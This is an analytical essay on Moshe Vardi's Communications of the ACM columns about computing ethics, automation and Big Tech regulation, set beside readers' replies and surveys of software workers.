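# Moshe Vardi's Communications of the ACM columns on computing ethics and Big Tech accountability

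## Who Moshe Vardi is and whom his column addresses

Moshe Y. Vardi is a computer scientist at Rice University in Houston, Texas. From 2008 to 2017 he was editor-in-chief of *Communications of the ACM* (*Communications* for short), the monthly magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest professional society in computing. He has since been a senior editor and has written a regular opinion column, "Vardi's Insights". Much of the column is about the harm that computing does and who should be held responsible for it. Possible answers include the large technology companies, the governments that have mostly not regulated them, and the column's own readers.

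His research gave little hint of this. A short biography at the World Economic Forum lists his fields as automated reasoning (programs that draw logical conclusions), database theory, computational complexity (how much time and memory a problem demands), and computer-aided verification (using logic to prove that a chip or program does what its designers intended). Such work rarely considers people. In an early editor's letter, Vardi conceded that in his own areas, databases and formal methods, he almost never came across a paper that considered usability.

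### The offshoring report and the editorship

Fears of job losses drew Vardi into public issues. In 2003 and 2004, soon after the dot-com crash, consultants forecast that millions of American software jobs would move to India. Politicians denounced "Benedict Arnold CEOs", and enrolments in computing, already low, fell again. ACM's council set up a task force with Vardi and Frank Mayadas as co-chairs and William Aspray as editor. Thirty volunteers, some of them social scientists, contributed, according to Communications of the ACM. The task force's report, *Globalization and Offshoring of Software*, by Aspray, Mayadas and Vardi, appeared in February 2006.

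Four years later, Vardi restated its reassuring main finding in *Globalization and Offshoring of Software Revisited*: people in rich countries did lose jobs to offshoring, but there was no evidence of a measurable effect on total IT employment there, and American jobs and pay in the field had recovered from the crash by 2005. Readers had pressed him for a "one-bit answer" on whether offshoring was good or bad. He asked in reply, "Good for whom?", and pointed out that trade had lifted tens of millions of Indians out of poverty while some people and places elsewhere lost. He returned to the question of who wins and who loses in nearly everything he later wrote on automation.

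The report also changed his career. It made "quite an impact", in his words, and John White, the ACM chief executive who had asked him to do the study, then asked him to run the magazine. Vardi tells the story in a Communications of the ACM interview, *Considering the Impact of Technology on Society*, where he calls the approach an "ambush" that the computer scientists Dave Patterson and Maria Klawe were in on. As editor, he widened the magazine's scope to include computing's place in society.

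### The readers, and whose opinion a column is

ACM members' dues include a subscription to *Communications*. In May 2017, a full member paid $99 a year, $40 of it for the magazine, and a student paid $42, according to the masthead (Communications of the ACM, 2017). The same issue had an article for working programmers on testing the MongoDB database and a survey of the game theory behind online contests. Vardi could therefore assume that his readers ranged from undergraduates to professors and included engineers at the companies he would criticise. Anyone can now read the magazine free online, but he still writes as an insider to other insiders, usually using "we".

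The insiders have close ties to industry. On the first page of that May issue, ACM and Google jointly congratulated Tim Berners-Lee, inventor of the World Wide Web, on winning the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, which Google funds. Vardi said in the interview that ACM "is embedded with these companies", that many academics take funding from them and that many of his own students go to work for them. He includes himself and his department in this description.

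A column in Communications of the ACM speaks only for the person who signs it. While Vardi was editor-in-chief, he wrote the "Editor's Letter", which carried more weight because of his office, though even there he argued in the first person. After 2017 he was a columnist but no longer the editor. The contents page of the March 2018 issue lists an "Editor's Letter" by his successor, Andrew Chien, and "Vardi's Insights" as separate departments. When readers objected to one of Vardi's columns that summer, he and Chien printed separate replies and gave different diagnoses. The column does not bind ACM's council or policy offices.

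The ACM Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct applies to every ACM member. In *How To Be An Ethical Technologist*, Vardi quotes a passage from it that begins "Computing professionals' actions change the world" and says they should think about the wider effects of their work, "consistently supporting the public good". ACM was rewriting the Code while Vardi was turning to these subjects. The May 2017 issue of *Communications* carried a second draft, and the March 2018 issue carried a letter headed "Keep the ACM Code of Ethics As It Is".

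### Automation and the people who lose by it

The first social issue Vardi wrote about repeatedly was automation's effect on work. In *The consequences of machine intelligence*, an October 2012 essay in Nextgov, he asked what would be left for people to do once machines could do almost any human job. He returned to the question with more evidence in *Is Information Technology Destroying the Middle Class?*, his February 2015 editor's letter in Communications of the ACM. The letter challenged a paper by David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, which the press had treated as proof that robots would not take everyone's job.

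Autor based his reassurance on what he called Polanyi's paradox: people know how to do many things that they cannot put into rules, so programmers cannot code those rules. Vardi accepted that this would hold for the next ten years or so. But Autor had also mentioned a way around it, machines that infer the unstated rules from human examples, and Vardi thought it risky to bet against that approach over fifty years. Present-day AI relies on that approach, so this part of the letter has held up well.

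The letter's other point described a change already visible in Autor's data. Computers were replacing routine office and factory work, which sits in the middle of the pay scale, while jobs at the top and bottom grew. Economists call this polarisation, and Autor found it in the United States and 16 European Union countries.

At a New York conference in June 2016, reported in Communications of the ACM, Vardi set this in a longer history. From 1945 to about 1980, he said, productivity, output, jobs and wages in the United States rose together. After that, productivity and output kept rising while real wages stagnated. American factories were producing more than ever with about as many workers as in 1947. He expected driverless vehicles to prevent most of the 1.25 million deaths a year in car crashes, but also to eliminate about ten million American jobs. The jobs figure is generous, because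 only about four million of those workers were professional drivers. Driving was a large part of the job for the rest, and some of them would presumably have stayed employed to do their other work.

It is harder than the talk suggested to tell how much of the damage since 1980 computing caused, because the timing also fits political and economic changes. In his later *How To Be An Ethical Technologist*, Vardi places the arrival of the personal computer within a few years of the elections of Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan, deregulation and freer trade. In his account, competition pushed manufacturers to automate, and computers made it possible.

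He then moved from jobs to the companies. In an article from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, he argues that more users give a company more data, which improves its machine-learning systems and so helps it keep its lead over smaller rivals. He also notes that in 1990 Detroit's three largest companies had a combined value of $65 billion and employed 1.2 million people, while in 2016 Silicon Valley's three largest had a value of $1.5 trillion and employed 190,000. That is roughly $54,000 of market value per worker in Detroit and nearly $8 million in Silicon Valley. Share prices are a poor measure of what a company produces, and a 1990 dollar bought more, but neither correction comes close to closing the gap.

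In the *Communications* interview, Vardi recalls that after one of his talks on automation and labour, a listener told him not to give such talks because they would be bad for funding. He no longer remembers who it was, and one remark is weak evidence of what the whole profession thinks. He also complains more broadly that computer scientists enjoy technical challenges but seldom consider the consequences of solving them.

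Vardi offers the Amish as a counter-example. He says they judge each new device by its likely effect on a way of life they have already chosen, though people assume they oppose technology. They want close communities, so they do without cars, which would let members travel too far from home. They have mobile phones because phones let people talk to each other, but they don't have smartphones or social media. The comparison has a weak point, since Amish elders can refuse a technology on behalf of everyone and nobody in computing has that authority. Vardi partly concedes this ("It's not clear that we can do like the Amish") and asks only that technologists stop and consider the impact. In his later columns, he keeps running into the problem of who could act if that impact turned out to be bad.

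### Weapons, breaches and the turn to regulation

In an editor's letter on lethal autonomous weapons, Vardi welcomed a public dispute among experts and wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, computing researchers had never before grappled in public with such a weighty issue. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), an American group to which he later devoted a column, had done so earlier. It opposed military plans that its members thought required more than computers could do. Its best-known target was the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's proposed shield against nuclear missiles. CPSR argued that nobody knew how to write software reliable enough for it.

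CPSR began in October 1981 as an electronic discussion among computer scientists at Stanford and at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, according to Stanford Libraries' *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, Records, 1980-2007*. Vardi calls the missile shield the group's "triggering event", which cannot be quite right, because Reagan did not announce his plan until March 1983. The history *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* shows that the group's first concern was nuclear war. It also credits the early members with being willing to question their profession's economic self-interest, which the listener at Vardi's talk was urging him not to do. CPSR incorporated in 1983, broadened its work to subjects such as privacy, and dissolved in May 2013, according to the guide to a second archive, Stanford Libraries' *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility records,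 1980-2004*. Vardi thinks its concerns of the 1980s look "remarkably prescient", and he has wanted ACM to take up the work.

By May 2017 he was asking for laws. In *Cyber Insecurity and Cyber Libertarianism*, his editor's letter for that month, he ran through recent failures: a breach at the US government's personnel office that exposed as many as 18 million people's records, two at Yahoo that compromised over a billion accounts, the leak of Democratic Party emails during the 2016 election. The cause he gives is commercial. Customers pay for what a system does, so companies build that first and mend security holes as they come to light. Each product may improve while the whole gets worse, if the industry creates new holes faster than it closes old ones, and the run of publicised attacks suggested to him that it does. (Publicised attacks are a rough gauge, since they also rise when more systems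 go online or more victims own up.)

He took his remedy from the car industry. Deaths per mile driven have fallen over a century, he wrote, mostly because of government regulation, and carmakers kept innovating. He asked why the United States had a National Transportation Safety Board but no "National Cyber Security Board". The example is a little off, because the transport board investigates accidents and recommends changes but does not write the rules for cars. He also dates it to 1926, but it was founded in 1967. His argument does not depend on the example. He was attacking cyber libertarianism, the belief that people should be free to follow their own tastes and interests online, and the industry's habit of saying that regulation stifles innovation. He has kept to this position. In *The People vs. Tech* (Communications of the ACM, March 2021), he welcomed a wave of antitrust suits against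 Google and Facebook as the latest in a line that began with the railroads.

### The techlash and the columns of 2018

Meanwhile, the public was turning against technology companies, a shift journalists called the "techlash". Brookings' *Techlash continues to batter technology sector* cites surveys in which Americans' trust in the technology sector fell from 78% in 2012 to 57% in 2021. The decline was uneven. Edelman (2018), the public relations firm behind those surveys, found a 19-point drop that year among the American "informed public", its term for educated people who follow the news closely, yet technology was still the most trusted business sector worldwide. Vardi's view of the public mood came largely from the press. At least three times, he has quoted a line by the *Wall Street Journal* columnist Peggy Noonan, who called Silicon Valley's executives "moral Martians".

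The scandal of that year involved Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. In *Computer science faces an ethics crisis. The Cambridge Analytica scandal proves it*, published in the *Boston Globe*, Zunger (2018) wrote that the firm had secretly harvested data from the accounts of 50 million Facebook users, built psychological profiles from the data and used them to help its clients manipulate voters. In his January 2025 column, *I Was Wrong about the Ethics Crisis*, Vardi dated talk of an ethics crisis in computing to this episode.

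The business behind the scandal was an ordinary one, which Harvard scholar Shoshana Zuboff named surveillance capitalism. Companies collect personal data to profit from it, chiefly through advertising. Vardi explains how this works in *How To Be An Ethical Technologist*. Users give away small pieces of information, the company assembles them into profiles, and machine-learning software matches the profiles to advertisements. The company also uses AI to choose what users see, to hold their attention longer and so sell more advertising. He regards all this as perfectly legal but unethical.

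*How the Hippies Destroyed the Internet*, Vardi's July 2018 column in Communications of the ACM, traces the internet's troubles to the slogan "Information wants to be free". The slogan came from Stewart Brand, a figure of the 1960s counterculture who co-founded the WELL, an early online community. Vardi argues that because users came to expect free information, search engines and social networks could earn money only by selling advertising. People still pay, because advertisers add the cost to the price of their goods, which makes it an "invisible tax". The advertising works only if the company gathers data on everyone. He would have preferred an open market with posted prices.

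Readers wrote in to disagree. Henry Lieberman and Christopher Fry blamed "the Suits" and pointed out that the tragedy of the commons, which Vardi had relied on, concerns resources that run out, whereas copying information does not use it up. George Rappolt instead argued that a social network is worth little to its first members and gains value as others join, so a new one has to be free to grow at all, regardless of any hippie influence. Charging would shrink the audience and make the network less valuable to those who stayed. John Markoff, a journalist and an early member of the WELL, added that radio and television had relied on advertising for half a century before Google did. Vardi answered that the suits were of course responsible, but that this did not absolve those who had insisted on free information. His critics have the better case on the history, since Rappolt's account explains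 the same outcome with fewer assumptions. None of them did much to answer his complaint about how the advertising model harms its users. In a separate reply, Chien wrote that Google had searched for nearly four years without finding another model to match advertising, and that perhaps only government regulation was stronger than such business forces.

Two months later, in *Move Fast and Break Things*, Vardi turned from hippies to business schools. The title was Facebook's motto until 2014, and he traces it to Clayton Christensen's theory of disruptive innovation, in which a newcomer starts with simple products at the bottom of a market and moves up until it displaces the established firms. Scholars have questioned whether the theory can predict anything. Vardi thinks that hardly matters, because executives believe it and act on it, and a description of how companies fail has become advice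 to break things. His example is Uber, which offered a far better service than taxis but treated local traffic laws as a technicality. Some of his other support is weaker, and he admits that a book he draws on, by Jonathan Taplin, is "thinly argued".

Vardi ends the column by asking his fellow professionals, who are "in the driver's seat", to drive very carefully. This appeal fits poorly with his letter of the year before, in which he credited safer roads mostly to regulation. In January 2019 he favored relying on the law.

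## Whether computing has an ethics crisis: the columns of 2019 and 2025

By the end of 2018, universities were hurriedly launching courses on computing and ethics in response to a perceived ethics crisis in the field, and the *New York Times* reported that some people wanted technology companies to appoint chief ethics officers. In his January 2019 column, *Are We Having An Ethical Crisis in Computing?*, Vardi disagreed that there was an ethics crisis. He thought computing was going through another "image crisis", like the one after the dot-com crash, and doubted that more emphasis on ethics would help.

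### The 2019 column: a crisis of public policy

Vardi starts with the car industry, which he had already used in 2017 to argue for regulation. Mass motoring began with the Ford Model T, which went into production in 1908. Vardi credits the fall in the road death rate since then to safer cars, safer roads, driver licensing and laws against drunk driving. He says ethics training for drivers had nothing to do with it, and he expects computing to follow the same course.

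He then discusses surveillance capitalism, the business model behind the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Advertising based on personal data is enormously profitable and, in many countries, legal. Vardi thinks it unreasonable to expect a for-profit company to give up such a business over ethical qualms, even when Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, publicly attacks the "data industrial complex". He therefore calls it "misguided" to criticise these companies for unethical business models, and argues that society should pass laws against the model if it finds it offensive.

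Vardi accepts that laws rest on moral judgements. He gives the example of the trade in human organs: we ban it because we find it repugnant, but we enforce the ban through public policy, "not via an ethics debate". He agrees with the industry that regulation stifles innovation, since the whole point of regulation is to chill the kinds of innovation that the public does not want. He admits that careless rules can chill other kinds too. He concludes the column by saying that computing has a public policy crisis, not an ethics crisis.

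The point about incentives is hard to answer. The car analogy is weaker, because the students in those new ethics courses will design the product, which makes them more like Ford's engineers than like drivers. An engineer who refuses to approve bad brakes can save lives before any law requires good ones. Vardi also prescribes regulation while saying that the industry has successfully lobbied against it for decades, and he does not say what the companies' employees should do in the meantime.

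### From companies to people

Vardi changed his mind in stages. An undated abstract for a Microsoft Research talk, Horvitz and Vardi's *An Ethical Crisis in Computing?*, matches the outlook of the 2019 column. It opens with *Ender's Game*, a science-fiction novel in which a boy fights what he thinks are simulated battles, then learns that he has destroyed a real planet. Vardi writes that computer scientists also thought they were playing a game. He concludes that "the ethical lens is too narrow" and that the real issue is how to deal with technology's impact on society.

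In his 2023 paper *How To Be An Ethical Technologist*, Vardi retold the Ender story and drew a different lesson. He dismissed talk of "corporate responsibility" and "machine ethics", arguing that corporations pursue profit and that people build the machines. "We should expect people to act ethically," he wrote. He meant academics as well as company staff, because the companies build on university research and hire university graduates. He had already reversed his position on the business model in a 2022 column, *ACM, Ethics, and Corporate Behavior*, where he called it unethical.

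The 2023 paper includes a case of employees who did raise hard questions. Timnit Gebru, technical co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, left abruptly in December 2020 after managers asked her to withdraw a paper on the risks and biases of large language models or remove the names of its Google co-authors. Google later fired Margaret Mitchell, another leading researcher on the team. Vardi tells the story to show the tension between an unethical business and a façade of ethics. It also shows that employees who speak up can lose their jobs, a risk he leaves out of his later column.

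He had also come to support teaching ethics. In the interview with Communications of the ACM, he describes a course on the ethics of technology that he helped design at Rice. Instead of taking a final exam, students write an essay on how they personally respond to the idea of professional social responsibility. He finds some of the essays moving, and says a few students almost seem to tell him, "I was blind, and now I can see."

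### The 2025 column: whether to work for Big Tech

In *I Was Wrong about the Ethics Crisis*, Vardi still holds that laws and regulation are the right way to deal with computing's harms. He withdraws only his denial that there is an ethics crisis, because his anxiety about those harms has "risen dramatically", and he points to five years of his own columns on corporate power, polarisation and other ills. Growing harm would justify more anxiety, but it does not show that people in computing are behaving badly. That requires a further argument, which he reaches by asking whether it is ethical to work for Big Tech, a question he says he had avoided until then.

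Vardi's test is the ACM Code's call to support the public good. He does not demand self-sacrifice. He quotes the Talmud on the need to be for oneself as well as others, and he accepts Adam Smith's point that people seeking profit often benefit society unintentionally. But markets do not always serve the public good, and he cites climate change as a proven failure. As an extreme example, he says that Big Tobacco surely does not support the public good, and he thinks most readers would agree that working there is unethical.

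The tobacco comparison shows that a lawful employer can be bad enough to avoid, but not whether Google or Apple is one. Cigarettes cause harm in ordinary use, while one technology company may run both a map service that nearly everyone finds useful and an advertising system that Vardi condemns. He seems to know this, since he answers his own question with "It depends".

Vardi's test case is Uber. He had criticised the company in 2018 for its attitude to traffic laws, and this time he asks about its employees. He quotes *Wired*'s description of Uber under its former chief executive Travis Kalanick, when it "skirted regulations, shrugged off safety issues" and tolerated widespread sexual harassment. Vardi is sure that many employees did not know what was going on, but equally sure that many others knew and kept working there. A whistleblower leaked more than 124,000 company files to the *Guardian*,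 but only in 2022. Vardi then cites the writer Upton Sinclair's remark that people rarely understand what they are paid not to understand. He believes that most Big Tech workers do not seem to ask themselves hard questions, and concludes from this that computing has an ethics crisis after all.

Vardi's conclusion rests on a belief about what other people think. An observer can't distinguish an engineer who agonised over leaving and stayed from one who never considered leaving. Vardi cites no survey or interview study, though several existed by then.

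### Whether the two columns contradict each other

The two columns conflict less than the later title implies. In 2019, Vardi was writing mainly about what to expect of companies, and in 2025 about what to expect of the people who work for them. One can consistently hold that a company will pursue any legal profit and that an engineer should sometimes refuse to help. The 2023 paper makes both claims.

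Still, Vardi changed his mind about more than emphasis. In 2019 he thought it misguided to call the advertising business unethical, and three years later he called it unethical himself. The Model T argument was also about individuals. If ethics training did nothing for drivers, it is unclear why appeals to conscience should work on programmers, and the 2025 column does not explain this.

If Vardi's appeal is meant to change what companies do, his argument from 2019 still applies, because a company can usually replace an employee who leaves. If he is telling people how to live, replacement does not matter much. Someone can turn down a job at a cigarette maker without believing that fewer people will smoke as a result. Vardi never says which he has in mind, though his talk of a crisis suggests that he wants more than for individuals to avoid taking part in wrongdoing.

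### The readers' replies

One reader commented on the 2025 column that blaming individual workers for their companies' ethical failures is unfair. The reader wrote that employees have few options when corporate expectations conflict with their values, and that similar pressures exist in other industries. The reader also objected to a talk Vardi gave in 2022. By the reader's account, Vardi noted that engineers work in groups while physicians work individually, yet concluded that engineers with ethical concerns should simply find jobs elsewhere.

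Another reply came from someone who had spent 17 years at Google and had recently moved to Meta. This reader complained that academics tend to see such companies as monocultures. The reader had found jobs there that involved keeping users safe or making sure the company understood and obeyed the law. These jobs were not glamorous or the easiest route to promotion, but the reader believed that people can improve the companies from inside. Like John Markoff in 2018, the reader also defended advertising by pointing to older media, including the penny newspapers of the 19th century. The reader feared that without advertising, most good information would end up behind a paywall.

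The history does not fully answer Vardi's complaint, because penny newspapers did not keep a file on each reader. The worry about paywalls is more serious. *A New Digital Divide?* (Miklian and Hoelscher, 2025) describes an internet that is splitting between people with money, who buy reliable news, and billions of others, who get free material full of advertising and, increasingly, cheap AI-generated text and video. This is a problem for both sides, because advertising has not kept good information free for everyone, and the posted prices Vardi wanted in 2018 would shut out many of the same people.

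### What technology workers ask, and what they do

In mid-2024, Miklian and Hoelscher also had a polling firm survey 421 software developers in Silicon Valley and the wider Bay Area, a group close to the people Vardi was writing about. Of these developers, 60% worked at companies with more than 1,000 employees. In the full sample, 78% agreed that technology products can unintentionally undermine democratic ideals such as civil liberties and fair elections. About half of that 78%, or roughly 40% of all the developers, saw such effects in their own company's products. Among both liberals and conservatives, roughly 80% reported ethical dilemmas at work. According to IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), more than half had also regretted the social impact of a project at their current employer.

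Although these developers are asking questions, 74% of them said they would build a feature that restricted "certain human freedoms or liberties", such as a security tool for watching citizens. The question was hypothetical and broadly worded, so the figure may overstate how many would do it. If it is even roughly right, Sinclair's remark needs adjusting, because salary seems to affect what developers do more than what they understand.

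One survey result lends some support to Vardi's view. Only 11% of developers in large companies thought their product did society more harm than good, compared with 38% in small start-ups. Miklian and Hoelscher suggest that start-ups may take on riskier ideas with less oversight, or that staff at big companies may be more cautious about admitting harm. Vardi could add that well-paid people have a motive not to see the harm. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

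Practitioners who have ethical concerns don't always raise them. In *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025) surveyed 217 software practitioners, recruited and paid through an online research platform. Some 57% reported ethical issues in their employer's software, and 38% of those who answered a further question said their employer had asked them to contribute to software they considered unethical. Among those who saw issues, only 19% said they rarely or never gave their views to more senior colleagues. A quarter said they could rarely or never intervene. The respondents came from more than 100 companies and a third lived in Africa, so the results reflect software work in general more than Big Tech.

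Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) give the best account of what happens after someone speaks up, in *It's about power*. They asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were supposed to work on, and what they did about it. They received 115 survey responses and interviewed 21 of the respondents. Military uses came up most often (17 people), followed by privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). The study cannot show how common such concerns are, because people who had them were the most likely to reply. Also, only 35 respondents worked at companies with 1,000 or more staff.

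One person interviewed by Widder and colleagues was asked to write software that rounded off the map coordinates of properties when checking whether they qualified for insurance. He saw that this would wrongly deny some people cover, and suggested that the program answer "maybe" for properties near a boundary. The client told him she did not care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit. Another interviewee worked for a payday lender and saw no point in complaining, because he objected to the whole business. The researchers found that bugs were easier to raise than anything that threatened profit, and that debts, dependants and work visas made people less willing to risk speaking up. One interviewee had tried alone to organise a union.

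The interviews also offer mixed evidence on whether resigning changes anything. One respondent who turned down a contract wrote that the company hired someone else, and wondered whether it would have been better to take the job and do it badly. Another heard that the client cancelled the project after he left. Both outcomes are plausible for small teams, but a company the size of Google can replace almost anyone.

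People at the start of their careers have more freedom to choose an employer, at least in principle. In *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. All came from institutions that taught AI ethics in some form, but 65% had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Respondents ranked pay first among six listed factors in choosing a job, with an average rank of 2.31, and ethical concerns last, at 5.01. Among those who had applied to a company involved in a practice that concerned them, only 55% said that learning about the practice made them less likely to apply. Many argued that somebody else would take the job anyway. Canadians in particular wrote of being desperate for work, and one said they would take an internship from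 Satan to avoid homelessness.

This is the best support for Vardi in the recent research, although the sample is small and unrepresentative. It also supports his earlier doubt that ethics courses would solve much.

But the same students underestimated each other's concern. About 30% were concerned or strongly concerned about military use of their work, while they guessed that only 17% of the field felt that way. On privacy, 22% were strongly concerned, but they guessed 1%. They had presumably heard little from their classmates and assumed they were indifferent. Vardi may also have mistaken Big Tech workers' silence for indifference.

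### Protest in 2026

Some workers have since become much more visible. In April 2026, Google announced a contract that lets the Pentagon use its AI for classified work. *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that around 600 employees opposed the contract, and that Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, resigned after what he described as months of pressing for stronger limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director had already left in June over the military contracts.

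Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who worked on saving energy in electricity grids, resigned in October over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) contrasts her with a wave of other researchers who quit because they feared that AI might turn against humanity. Liguori told Breese that she had come to think of her own project as "building the nice face of the devil" (*The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, 2026). More than 1,000 Amazon employees have signed AECJ's *AI Open Letter*, asking management for a more responsible rollout of AI.

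A thousand signatures are a small fraction of Amazon's workforce, and Vardi wrote "by and large", so none of this refutes him. Most of the Google protesters were also objecting to military work rather than the advertising business he considers unethical. But the resignations do undermine his inference from silence. Liguori said her contract in principle barred her from criticising Google for life, and that colleagues kept quiet because they feared reprisals. Her remarks appear in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* ("I am ashamed of my work"; 王, 2026), a Chinese report on interviews by the BBC. Google replied that staff have safe channels for raising concerns and that it forbids retaliation. Breese credits Liguori with helping to force a U-turn by Google on gagging former staff. If that is right, one employee's protest helped change a very large company's rule about speech, though not the contract she had resigned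 over.

### A rival diagnosis: too little social science

*Communications* has also published an argument that neither law nor conscience addresses the root of the problem. *Why Computing Belongs Within the Social Sciences* opens with Alan Greenspan, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, who admitted to Congress after the 2008 financial crash that his view of the world had been wrong. The article argues that the computing field needs to make a similar admission. It has taught its students that computational thinking can explain almost anything, so they know little about power, institutions or how people behave. The early internet had weak security partly because its designers were naive about human motives. AI researchers were surprised to find human prejudice in their training data, although introductory anthropology courses have warned for decades that observers bring their biases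 with them.

On this view, a compulsory ethics course may even do harm, because a single such course among many technical ones gives students the impression that the subject is marginal. The author would drop a few computing courses to make room for required social science and would hire sociologists, lawyers and anthropologists into computing departments. When colleagues say the timetable is full, the author replies that many programmes already leave out web development, the largest source of jobs for their graduates, assuming students can pick it up later.

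This view agrees with Vardi's 2019 column that ethics teaching is a poor remedy, but on this view the problem is what computer scientists do not know, while Vardi blames missing laws. Some responses to the student survey fit this explanation. One respondent was relaxed about mass data collection because "I don't have anything to hide", and a course on surveillance might have changed that student's mind. It would have done less for the engineer with the insurance software, who already understood the harm and had worked out how to avoid it.

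## Corporate power and regulation: social media, click-through contracts and AI

Engineers who object to a product can seldom stop a large company from selling it, so Vardi has repeatedly written about what governments could do. In 2019 he called for laws against the surveillance business model but did not say what they should contain. In two later columns he proposed breaking up the largest social media companies and voiding the contracts that users accept without reading. He then wrote about the profit motive in AI.

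### Facebook as the only public square

Vardi's November 2020 column, *What Should Be Done About Social Media?*, starts from Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, the American law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. A newspaper can be sued over a letter it prints, but Facebook generally can't be sued over a user's post. Vardi doubted that Congress could have imagined social media in 1996. He also thought Facebook was far from neutral, since its algorithms choose what each user sees. By 2020 the platforms were removing "bad speech", and Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had publicly asked for more regulation.

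Vardi saw two problems with treating Facebook as a publisher. First, Facebook had more than 2.5 billion users and just over 50,000 employees, or about one employee for every 50,000 users. Software would have to do most of the checking, and people are good at getting around it. Second, even if the software worked, he did not want one company deciding what almost a third of humanity could say, a power that no government has. Newspaper editors make such decisions too, but there are many newspapers. He therefore asked whether Facebook should have to spin off Instagram and WhatsApp, and whether Google should have to spin off YouTube.

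A reader, M. Grossman, objected that Vardi had not really connected speech with size, because a company a third as big as Facebook could also succeed or fail at regulating speech. Vardi replied that nobody complains about the *New York Times* controlling what it prints, because it has many competitors, whereas Facebook is "effectively the sole public square of cyberspace". But Grossman was asking how well a platform polices speech, while Vardi's reply was about who gets to decide. Breaking up Facebook would help with the problem of who decides, but it might not improve the policing. Vardi later gave evidence for Grossman's point when he wrote in 2024 that hate speech had surged on Twitter, a much smaller network, after Elon Musk bought it and fired most of its trust and safety staff.

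The spin-offs would also have left Facebook itself with well over two billion users. Another reader, Richard Altmaier, suggested dividing it into three competing companies in each region, hoping they would adopt different censorship policies. His suggestion fits Vardi's reasoning better than Vardi's own proposal does. But George Rappolt had pointed out in the 2018 exchange about free information that people join the network their friends use, so one of the three might well end up with all the users.

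In December 2020 the US Federal Trade Commission sued to undo Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. It lost in November 2025, when a federal judge counted TikTok and YouTube as competitors and ruled that the agency had not shown that Meta, as the company is now called, still held a monopoly. The ruling weakens Vardi's claim that "there is only one Facebook", at least as a description of today's market. But it deals with competition for users' time, and a neighbourhood group that organises on Facebook can't easily move to TikTok.

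### Myanmar, Facebook's documents and the iPhone

By January 2024, Vardi was accusing his own profession in *Computing, You Have Blood on Your Hands!* The column begins with hate speech and then turns to Myanmar, where the army and armed locals massacred Rohingya Muslims in 2017. In 2022, Amnesty International accused Meta of having "substantially contributed" to human rights violations against the Rohingya. It alleged that Facebook's algorithms had amplified hostile content and that the company had ignored activists' pleas while profiting from the extra engagement.

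Amnesty is a campaigning organisation, but Facebook itself had conceded in 2018 that it had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. There is a strong case that the company made the persecution of the Rohingya worse, although that persecution began decades before Facebook existed and nobody can say how many people would have lived without the platform.

Vardi also quotes from the internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave to Congress and the press in 2021. One reads, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who had already reported body image problems, a much narrower group than the quotation suggests. Another reads, "We are not actually doing what we say we do publicly." The documents are evidence that Facebook's staff knew about some of the harm, which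 matters more to an argument about responsibility than the number of people harmed. They are a poor guide to that number.

The column is weakest on suicide. Vardi cites official figures showing that the suicide rate among American children aged 10 to 14 nearly tripled from 2007 to 2017. He notes that Apple released the iPhone in June 2007 and that Facebook released its iPhone app in July 2008, and asks, "Coincidence?" It could be, and the two dates do not explain the increase. Many things changed in that decade, which began with a severe recession. Few ten-year-olds owned an iPhone in its first years, and Facebook's rules barred children under 13. The rate also started very low, at roughly one death per 100,000 children a year, so a fairly small number of additional deaths could triple it.

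Both sides of the debate over social media and mental health can cite research. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin studied American colleges, which Facebook reached at different times from 2004 onwards. They found in 2022 that students' mental health worsened after Facebook arrived, compared with colleges that did not have it yet. This method is much closer to an experiment than comparing two dates. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, however, found in 2019 that the use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being among adolescents in three large surveys. The two findings are compatible because a weak average association can hide serious harm to a minority, and because the first study covered college students using an early version of Facebook on computers. Neither study shows that phones caused the rise in child suicides.

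Vardi mentions that dozens of US states were suing Meta over its part in the youth mental health crisis. The states accuse the company of designing features to keep young people hooked and of misleading the public about the risks, which Meta denies. In October 2024 a federal judge in California let much of their case go ahead but held that Section 230 blocked some of it. A state can win a deception claim by showing that Meta's public statements were misleading, and internal documents like those Frances Haugen leaked are most useful for proving this.

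Vardi argues that a technology people thought "cool" a decade earlier became so dangerous because of an "obsession with efficiency" at the expense of resilience. He had made the same argument in May 2020 about the lessons of COVID-19 for computing. A resilient system keeps working when something goes wrong, but this usually takes spare capacity, which an efficient system has little of because it looks like waste in normal times. He writes that, in the name of efficiency, computing tried to eliminate all friction, moved fast and broke things, and let a few huge corporations dominate the industry.

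Efficiency explains some of the harm better than the rest. When sharing a post takes one tap, a false rumour can spread as easily as a birthday photo, and a small delay might slow it down. It is less clear that efficiency explains the harm in Myanmar. If activists warned the company and it failed to act, that looks more like neglect.

### Contracts that nobody reads

Click-through contracts have also removed friction from agreeing to terms. They typically limit the company's liability, let it use personal data and send disputes to private arbitration instead of court. Lawyers call them contracts of adhesion because users must accept or reject the terms without negotiating. Technology companies therefore write many of the rules for their own conduct.

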